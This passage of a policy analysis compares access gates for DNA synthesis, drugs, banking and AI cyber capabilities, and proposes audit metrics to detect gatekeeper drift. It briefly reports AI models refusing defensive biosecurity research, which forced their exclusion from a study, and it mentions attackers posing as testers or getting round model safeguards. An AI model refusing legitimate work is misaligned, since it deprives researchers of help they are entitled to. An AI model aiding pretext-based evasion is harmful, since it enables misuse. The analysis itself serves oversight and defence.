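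Checking a customer costs far more than checking a sequence. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British estimates that, for a gene-length order, checking the customer costs £0.95 and checking the sequence costs £0.10. For flagged orders, the figures are £73 and £0.53. According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, many respondents to the US government's consultation on its guidance said the greatest cost was paying experts to review false alarms.

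Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do some of this work. They paired each of 41 researchers with public records with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Two human experts and five AI models from 2025 checked each researcher's affiliation, institution, email domain and presence on sanctions lists, and looked for relevant earlier work. The humans correctly decided whether to flag a concern 89.0 percent of the time, at $14.04 per customer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 90.2 percent of the time and cost $1.18 per customer, including a human's review of its report. Neither cost includes contacting the customer for more information.

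The sample is too small to show which was more accurate, but the saving is large enough to matter. Frequent refusals on biosecurity grounds forced the researchers to exclude several models, including GPT-5, which is another case of safeguards blocking defensive work.

Screeners were inconsistent even with written criteria. In a sample of 126 wrong decisions by humans and models, about 40 percent did not follow the criteria for flagging a customer. For example, screeners often failed to flag a personal email address when the customer was an otherwise reputable scientist in China. The models missed a concern in 15 percent of all their email domain checks on Chinese customers, and in under 5 percent of those on customers from other regions.

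These results show how well screeners handle real researchers with public records, but they show much less about how screeners handle liars. In a small separate test with a fabricated customer, all ten AI configurations caught most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the customer's false institution as genuine. Acelas and colleagues want humans to make the final decision. They also suggest using the same approach to check people who want access to AI models with biological capabilities. The screening models would need a much larger test against deliberate deception before anyone relied on them for that.

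### Strict suppliers and lax ones

*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) argues that careful DNA suppliers pay for screening and risk losing buyers who want faster delivery and fewer questions. It calls current practice "highly uneven" and points out that there is no agreed way to verify a supplier's claim to screen. In 2023, researchers placed test orders with a number of suppliers, and most filled them.

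Screening costs less than a pound on average, which probably drives few customers away. But a flagged order costs the supplier about £73, and the customer has to find documents and wait. Lax suppliers therefore appeal most to customers who regularly need sensitive genes. Most of these customers are honest scientists in a hurry, but anyone with something to hide would also prefer a lax supplier.

The share of suppliers that screen can overstate how much protection screening provides. If 80 percent of suppliers screened perfectly, a malicious buyer who picked one at random would fail 80 percent of the time, but a buyer who knew which suppliers were lax would never fail. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that reflect this, including that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that there is enough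 secrecy that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

A law that bound every supplier would remove the commercial advantage of lax screening. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) argues that it would let suppliers compete on equal terms at modest cost, since free screening software is available. Leading American DNA makers support such a law. Their support shows that they find the duties bearable, but because they already screen, they would also gain from a rule that raised costs for competitors that don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the risks.

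### The law in late 2026

As of July 2026, no country explicitly required DNA suppliers to screen their customers, according to Acelas and colleagues. The United States had come closest. Its voluntary guidance dates from 2010, and in 2024 the White House made federal funding for life-science research conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement was due within months but didn't appear until 5 November 2026.

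Under the new policy, researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the main change is that the policy moves away from relying on suppliers' own attestations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the services that screen orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by simulating attacks.

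Prescription databases leave out refused requests. DNA screening has the same weakness, but reporting could fix it. If a supplier reports a suspicious order it refused, the authorities can learn of the attempt and connect it with attempts elsewhere, provided that someone reads the reports and that suppliers don't file so many that the useful ones get lost.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties should give universities a strong reason to know what their laboratories order. But Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a heavy extra workload for biosafety officers, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reactions gathered by the journal Science. An overworked officer may sign forms without reading them closely, and the signature would then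 add little assurance beyond the customer's own statement.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's work depends on funding that it may not get. The government will also publish a list of approved suppliers, which honest buyers need. The list partly conflicts with the secrecy that Monrad and colleagues want, although a supplier that isn't on it may still screen.

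Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the main gap. NTI, a security non-profit, wants Congress to combine them into a law covering every company that sells to US or foreign customers, whoever funds the buyer. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening. Screening matters to AI companies because a supplier that refuses the DNA could still stop someone who had obtained dangerous advice from an AI model.

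The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make suppliers assess whether customers have a legitimate need for "biotechnology products of concern". The proposal compares this duty to a bank's customer check, and it was still a draft in July. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what the British government expects, but following it is voluntary. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

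### Judging a gate when the feared event is very rare

Of the older systems, DNA screening is the most similar to controlling dangerous AI capabilities. Malicious DNA customers are probably very rare, but supplying even one could contribute to an epidemic, whereas false claims to a cannabis doctor may be common but each does little harm. The supplier also can't see what happens in the customer's laboratory. It may never learn whether a customer it refused was an attacker or a legitimate scientist with poor paperwork, and if it does supply an attacker, the sale looks like any other.

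A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the gate works. Let N be the number of orders, p the share that are malicious, b the share of malicious orders that pass the gate, and v the chance that a success ever becomes known. The chance of having no known failures is approximately

e^(−N·p·b·v)

Suppose that two suppliers each handle 10 million orders in a decade and that one order in 10 million is malicious. The strict supplier lets through 10 percent of malicious orders and the lax one 95 percent. If every success became known, the strict supplier would have a 90 percent chance of a clean decade and the lax one 39 percent. If only one success in ten became known, the chances would be 99 and 91 percent, and their records would hardly distinguish them. (These figures are invented.)

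The same uncertainty affects estimates of the value of screening. Franz and colleagues cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Such a figure depends on a guess about how often attacks would otherwise occur. If benefits are proportional to that rate, the return on £1 would be 35 pence if the true rate were a tenth of the guess and £35 if it were ten times the guess. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding and a binding law. It models the uncertainty about rare disasters and counts the value of legitimate research that screening delays, changes or drives abroad.

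Test orders avoid much of this problem because the testers know which customers are fake and can count how many get through, as Findley and colleagues did with their invented consultants. Monrad and colleagues want 90 percent of suppliers to identify worrying sequences in realistic tests by 2030. That target doesn't cover the harder task of judging whether a customer has a good reason for wanting a dangerous gene. EBRC is developing customer profiles for testing suppliers, which could measure this. If the profiles include honest scientists at little-known laboratories, the tests would also show how many of them a strict supplier turns away.

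## What the cases share, where they differ, and how AI programmes compare

In all nine older systems below except police searches, the checker's income comes from the people it checks, as an AI company's does. "Later use" means what people do with the drug, account, data or DNA after approval.

| Case | Who states the purpose | Who checks it | Who pays the checker | Can the checker see later use? | What happened |
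|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cannabis, US | Patient | Certifying doctor | Patient | No | A few doctors approved a large share of patients |
| Online cannabis, Germany | Patient | Doctor on a telemedicine platform | Patient | No | Imports grew about sixfold in two years |
| Opioids, US | Patient | Doctor, then pharmacist | Patient or insurer | Only further prescriptions | Fewer patients used many doctors once states required database searches |
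| Stimulants online, US | Patient | Clinician at a telehealth company | Patient, by subscription | Only further prescriptions | A jury convicted two leaders of Done |
| Bank accounts | Business | Bank | The same business | Yes, every payment | TD Bank left 92 percent of its volume unmonitored |
| Shell companies | Client | Company formation firm | The same client | No | Clients who looked corrupt could get anonymous companies as easily as others |
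| Credit reports | Business | Data broker | The same business | Only how many reports it buys | Fraudsters obtained nearly 10,000 reports |
| Licence-plate searches | Police officer | The officer's department, usually afterwards | Taxpayers | Further searches, but not what officers do with the results | About a fifth of 12 million searches had only a vague reason |
| Synthetic DNA | Scientist | Supplier, sometimes with a biosafety officer | The scientist's institution | No | Most suppliers filled researchers' test orders in 2023 |

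The cannabis records come closest to showing drift, a decline over time in the value of stated purposes. Colorado's registry filled with patients who cited only pain, and German imports grew sharply while insured prescriptions barely rose. But the company formation firms seem never to have learned much from what clients told them. An explanation of drift should also help show why some stated purposes had little value from the start.

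### Why a stated purpose loses its value

A useful requirement is harder for a liar to meet than for an honest applicant. A real landlord can easily give a data broker the address of a building, for example, while a fraudster has to find or fake one. Ticking boxes on a questionnaire, as German patients do, or writing just "research purposes", as DNA customers often do, is easy for both. A fee doesn't separate them either if both pay it. American cannabis patients usually pay a doctor $100 or more, and that probably keeps few recreational users out.

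The licence-plate logs are a stronger counterexample. Officers could easily type any reason, yet some wrote "protest", and one wrote that he was looking for a woman who had had an abortion. They had little reason to lie, because the software ran the search whatever they typed. A claim that is easy to make can stay fairly honest as long as nothing depends on it. People start to shape their answers when those answers determine their access or get them into trouble.

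Categories can also stretch until they cover almost everyone. Florida's doctors certify patients with anxiety and insomnia by comparing those complaints to post-traumatic stress disorder, and nobody has to lie. A wider category can even reduce lying, because fewer patients have to exaggerate. A regulator who counts false statements would then see an improvement, even if the rule was meant to keep most people away from the drug and had failed to. Stretching doesn't explain what went wrong at Done, where the definition of ADHD stayed the same and the company pressed clinicians to prescribe to people who didn't meet it.

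Payment is the explanation legal scholars have studied most. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should punish private parties, such as accountants, who could have disrupted a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. One answer is that the law seldom needs to, because careless gatekeepers lose business. In *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers*, Choi (1998) argues that contracts alone often give certifiers enough reason to screen accurately, though markets may fail.

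*The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers* (Gerner-Beuerle, 2009) explains how this should work for an investment bank. If the bank sells a weak company's shares as a good investment, the buyers lose money. At the next sale they demand a discount, so the bank has to charge its clients lower fees. This works only if the market is competitive and investors can tell careful banks from careless ones. Gerner-Beuerle doubts that even the market for auditors is competitive, because four firms audited about 80 percent of public companies in the United States and Europe.

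A more basic problem with purpose-based access is that gatekeepers may not lose business by being lenient. A bank that sells bad shares harms the investors it wants to sell to next time. But the victims of identity theft never chose ChoicePoint and couldn't take their business elsewhere, and a cannabis patient may prefer a careless doctor. A reputation for leniency can then help a gatekeeper, as it did for clinics that offered refunds to patients they refused.

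Still, the desire for fees explains deliberate leniency, as at Done, better than it explains ordinary carelessness. When Findley and colleagues offered company formation firms extra money for confidentiality, the firms were no more willing to skip identity documents. Banks didn't respond to larger sums either. Police departments earn nothing from a search but accept "investigation" as a reason, and some DNA suppliers pay for screening that no law requires.

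Another explanation, that nobody sees what applicants do after approval, fits only some of the cases. Cannabis doctors and DNA suppliers don't see it, but TD Bank could see every payment and chose not to look at most of them. Cerebral, the online mental health company, had records of its own refusals and still gave some refused patients another prescriber.

In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power offered a reason for such failures when he described auditing as a ritual of verification. Auditors often can't inspect an activity itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce the records they want, and the audit reassures everyone whether or not the activity has improved. TD Bank's monitoring programme, which looked adequate on paper, fits this description, as does a log that records a reason for each search but is uninformative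 to most readers.

Power's theory fits less well when outsiders read the records for their own purposes. Journalists and campaigners found the abortion search and the protest searches in logs that police departments had kept mainly for themselves. Much depends on whether the person reading the records has a reason to look for trouble. Power (2021) allows for such cases in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*. He argues that keeping an audit trail gets people into the habit of producing records that auditors can check, but that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may add value.

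The last explanation is that controls end up burdening honest users. Germany withdrew insurance cover from its most thoroughly checked cannabis patients, banks closed charities' accounts, and American doctors cut the doses of people in pain. This can make screening worse as well as unfair. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are malicious. If a tedious form makes 3,000 honest applicants give up but deters no malicious ones, the malicious share rises from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. Florida's crackdown on pain clinics is the clearest exception, because it mainly affected high-risk prescribers.

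None of these explanations is enough alone. In the worst cases, the checker makes or saves money by not looking, and the victims have no say over who does the checking. This is true of Done, ChoicePoint and TD Bank. It is partly true of the police searches, because checking officers takes up a department's time and the drivers those officers look up can't choose a different department.

### Which controls worked

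The grades below depend on the kind of evidence for each control's effect. "Strong" means researchers compared similar places or firms with and without the control. "Moderate" means a large change followed the control, but something else could explain part of it. "Weak" means there are only individual successes, or a change too unclear to interpret.

| Control | Best evidence | Grade | Main doubt |
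|---|---|---|---|
| Required consultation of records | Comparisons of US states with and without required database searches | Strong | Much of the effect may come from the hassle of searching |
| Penalties on gatekeepers | Florida's crackdown, and an experiment that mentioned tax enforcement to company formation firms | Strong that gatekeepers react, weak that they judge better | Frightened gatekeepers also refuse honest people |
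| Evidence from a third party | Colorado's cardholders aged 18 to 20 fell by about 70 percent after the state required a second doctor | Moderate | The price of a card also rose |
| Comparison of use with purpose | Police audits that caught officers looking up partners, and Anthropic's discovery of spies posing as testers | Weak | Nobody knows how many offenders it misses |
| Random audits | The busiest Michigan doctor's share of patients fell after audits began | Weak | The busiest doctors as a group may have kept their share |

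Required consultation has the best evidence, but its effects on Medicare patients were modest, and it works only against people who have to return for more pills. The AI equivalent would be a shared record of refused and banned users that every company had to check before approving a user. It would help against an attacker who tries one company after another or needs access for months, but not against one who is approved on the first attempt and needs only one answer.

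Penalties change what gatekeepers do, though not always for the better. After prosecutions and dose guidelines, some doctors became reluctant to treat patients in pain at all. Takáts's model of bank reporting similarly predicts that large fines lead banks to report everyone. Zittrain (2006) explains in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* that Kraakman counted such harm to innocent people among the drawbacks of making gatekeepers liable. A company that can be fined for approving a bad applicant should therefore also face some consequence for wrongly refusing a good one, such as an appeal it has to answer.

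Colorado's requirement for a second doctor is the third-party check with a measured effect, but it is probably not the best one, because the second doctor sees the same patient, hears the same story and also charges a fee. A biosafety officer's signature should be better evidence, unless the institution itself is hiding something, but nobody has measured whether requiring it stops dishonest orders.

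Random audits have a weak grade partly because they have rarely been tried properly. Pennsylvania's health department said it had no authority to audit its doctors, and Michigan's audits began only a few years before adult sales changed the market. Audits are more likely to catch someone who misuses access repeatedly, because each misuse is another chance of detection.

Some of the most effective measures did not depend on judging anyone's purpose. Florida stopped doctors from selling most opioids in their own clinics, and triplicate forms kept a drug company's sales force away from five states. Flock Safety's shorter data retention limits what a lying officer can learn. Anthropic similarly gives Claude Security customers a list of flaws instead of direct access to the model. These measures limit what a liar gains from approval, so they still help when the screening fails.

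### AI programmes beside the older cases

A row for AI access would begin much like the row for credit reports, with the applicant stating a purpose to the company that sells the product and then paying that company to use it. Unlike a seller of credit reports, an AI company can often see use as it happens. According to Zittrain, Kraakman distinguished several roles for gatekeepers, including bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who watch and influence a client over a long relationship. A cannabis doctor is at most a bouncer, while an AI company can be both and can stop a conversation halfway through.

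Monitoring only works on what the company can see. Some organisations use Claude under agreements that keep no prompts or answers, and an attacker can divide a job among several accounts or give part of it to a competitor's model. Anthropic also can't tell from a request whether the target's owner has agreed to it. When Chinese state hackers posed as security testers, monitoring detected them only after some of their break-ins had succeeded. That was still much better than a certifying doctor could have done. But TD Bank had similar visibility and failed to use it, so outsiders can't assume that a company monitors well just because it can.

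Anthropic and OpenAI have less financial incentive to approve applicants than a cannabis clinic does in one respect, because they can still sell their public models to someone they refuse. The incentive may be stronger for large customers, since a security firm that doesn't get the access it wants from one company might take all its business to the other. Either company would also suffer if investigators traced a disaster to one of its approved users, a reason for caution that few certifying doctors have. That reason is weaker when victims can't tell which model the attacker used.

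Gerner-Beuerle's two conditions suggest that reputation won't be enough to keep screening strict, because few companies offer models at this level and they publish almost nothing about how well their screening works. A security firm can compare the two programmes' prices, delays and refusals, but outsiders can't compare how many attackers each one approves, and customers have little reason to care. Customers therefore mostly push the companies towards easier approval.

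The older cases are a poor guide to how many attackers to expect. Many of the people who lied to a cannabis doctor probably wanted a mild drug, a lower tax or freedom from prosecution. If a third of cannabis patients gave a pretext, that wouldn't mean a third of AI applicants do, let alone that a third are criminals. Most people who exaggerate on an AI application may be hobbyists and students who want fewer refusals.

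Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people have approved access, 100 of them gave a false purpose, and two of those 100 intend harm. An audit that found all 100 false statements would be accurate, but 98 of the people it identified would intend no harm. Banning all 100 for lying might be reasonable, but the number of bans would be almost useless for estimating how many attacks were prevented. Synthetic DNA is a better guide to this part of the problem because malicious customers are also rare there.

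The cannabis case still helps show how gatekeepers behave. A reviewer who reads "authorised security testing" on hundreds of applications, and rarely learns of any harm, is in much the same position as a doctor who hears about back pain all day. The meaning of "defensive work" can also broaden, as the meaning of the ten conditions on Florida's list did, when customers keep asking for things that fall between validating a flaw and developing an exploit.

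Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability, which Zittrain quotes in full, can help decide whether the law should make AI companies responsible for whom they approve. First, there must be serious misconduct that ordinary penalties can't deter, such as spying by foreign agents with false identities. Second, gatekeepers must lack enough incentive of their own to prevent it, which is partly true of AI companies. Third, the law must be able to make gatekeepers detect misconduct at reasonable cost, and AI companies already run automated checks on their customers' requests. Fourth, gatekeepers must be able to prevent misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have. This condition is the most doubtful, because anyone can download a capable model and run it without asking a company.

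### How far open-weight models undercut the gate

File-sharing companies posed the same problem twenty years ago. Zittrain describes how Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of similar software. Newer networks often had no central service for a court to shut down. An open-weight model likewise runs on the user's own machine, where its developer can't read the requests or close the account.

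*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models are much cheaper to run, and that AISI warns defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

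Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar estimate, based on a combined index of cyber tests on which GLM-5.3 is the best open model. The gap is shorter on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. Raschka's index isn't specific to hacking, so the longer estimates are a better guide for a cyber programme.

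A gap of a few months can still matter a lot. In July, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but couldn't complete the hardest levels. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with both exploits and attacks.

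The best closed models have also improved quickly. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models broke into a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the capabilities that those safeguards and the access programmes restrict.

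If open models stay four to seven months behind, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, should be available to download between about March and June 2027. Restricting access to today's best models therefore mainly gives defenders a head start, and the benefit depends on how they use it. A software company could find and repair a flaw in January, before an open model could find it in May, but a hospital that never installs the repair would still be vulnerable.

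A simple calculation shows how much the alternative matters. Let b be the share of attackers who pass the gate, as before, and let s be how much harm an attacker can do with the best alternative, as a share of the harm possible with the restricted model. If everyone whom the gate stops uses the alternative, the gate prevents this share of the harm:

(1 − b)(1 − s)

A strict gate that lets through 10 percent of attackers prevents 72 percent of the harm if the best alternative is 20 percent as harmful, but only 18 percent if the alternative is 80 percent as harmful. In the second case, even perfect screening would prevent only 20 percent. These values for the alternative's relative harm, s, are invented, and no test has measured s. The best alternative might also be a public closed model whose safeguards the attacker has learned to get around.

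Criminals do seem to be making this substitution, and ReliaQuest found forum threads that rank uncensored models. Some users prefer a model they can run privately, without relying on a provider to keep their session open, to a more capable commercial one. Attackers who exploit familiar weaknesses may lose little by switching, but a group that needs a new flaw in well-protected software loses much more. Such a group is also the most likely to seek approved access under a pretext.

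The value of s will change, so a gate should change with it. Under one proposal for differential access in cybersecurity, developers would consider promoting access for defenders once openly available models can do the same things. Keeping the restriction after that would stop few attackers, while honest testers would still have to apply and wait. The developer could then move its checks to newer abilities that open models don't yet have.

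The measurements above concern hacking. Biology differs because an attacker who gets a complete answer about a virus from an open model still needs materials, equipment and skill. A DNA supplier can refuse an attacker's order even if no AI company ever saw the question. A hacker often needs only a computer and a target, so the next barrier after the model is the target's own security.

### Figures that would reveal drift

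The approval rate is one of the least useful figures, though outsiders would naturally look at it first. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 applicants are malicious and the gate approves 95 percent of the honest ones. If it also stops 90 percent of the malicious applicants, it approves 9,415 people. If it has drifted until it approves malicious applicants at almost the same rate as honest ones, it approves about 9,500. The approval rate has then risen by less than one percentage point, which could easily happen because honest applicants got better at filling in the form.

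A programme would have to publish several figures together, for each access tier and at regular intervals.

| Figure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fake malicious applications that pass | Whether dishonest applicants are finding it easier to get in | Testers may lie better or worse than real attackers |
| Share of known honest applicants who pass, and how long they wait | Whether stricter checks are falling on honest users | Easy cases make the gate look fair |
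| Stated purposes, grouped, with the approval rate for each | Whether everyone is converging on one acceptable reason | Honest applicants also copy the company's guidance |
| Share of randomly chosen users who can document their purpose | How common false purposes are among approved users | A liar can forge a contract |
| Access withdrawn, by cause | The minimum number of false purposes, resold accounts and thefts | A low number may mean weak monitoring |
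| Share of planted misuse that monitors catch, and how fast | How much a clean record is worth | Planted cases may be too obvious |
| Share of approved use that the company can review | How much use nobody can compare with the stated purpose | Being able to review use doesn't mean that anyone does |

The fake applications are the most valuable, as test orders are for DNA suppliers, and 50 a year are enough to detect a large change. If five of 50 fake applicants passed one year and 15 the next, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A rise from five to seven could easily be chance, so detecting small changes would take hundreds of tests. The testers should include skilled liars with real companies and real certificates, since a crude forgery tests only the identity check.

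Random audits could instead estimate how many approved users lack evidence of their stated work. An auditor could pick 200 approved users a year and ask each for a contract, a bug report or an employer's confirmation that matches some of their recent work, much as the FTC made ChoicePoint check its customers. If all 200 could provide it, the auditor could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of approved users lacked such evidence. That would suggest ordinary pretexts were uncommon, but it wouldn't rule out ten attackers among 10,000 users, because a sample of 200 would probably include none of them.

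Companies have a fair reason to withhold some of this. Attackers could use a published pass rate for each tier to decide where to apply, and the DNA researchers who want to keep lax suppliers hard to identify have the same worry. A company could publish after a delay, once it has fixed the weakness, and give a government institute the current figures in confidence. Someone other than the company should choose the fake applicants and the audit sample. Otherwise the company could design tests it expects to pass, and the results would be another example of the ritual auditing that Power describes.

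The definitions also have to stay the same from year to year. Michigan's two audits counted different numbers of busy doctors, which made it hard to tell whether anything had improved. Anthropic reorganised its cyber programme into three tiers in October 2026 and had changed the published criteria again by December. After such a change, a company could run the same fake applications under both the old and new rules and publish both pass rates.
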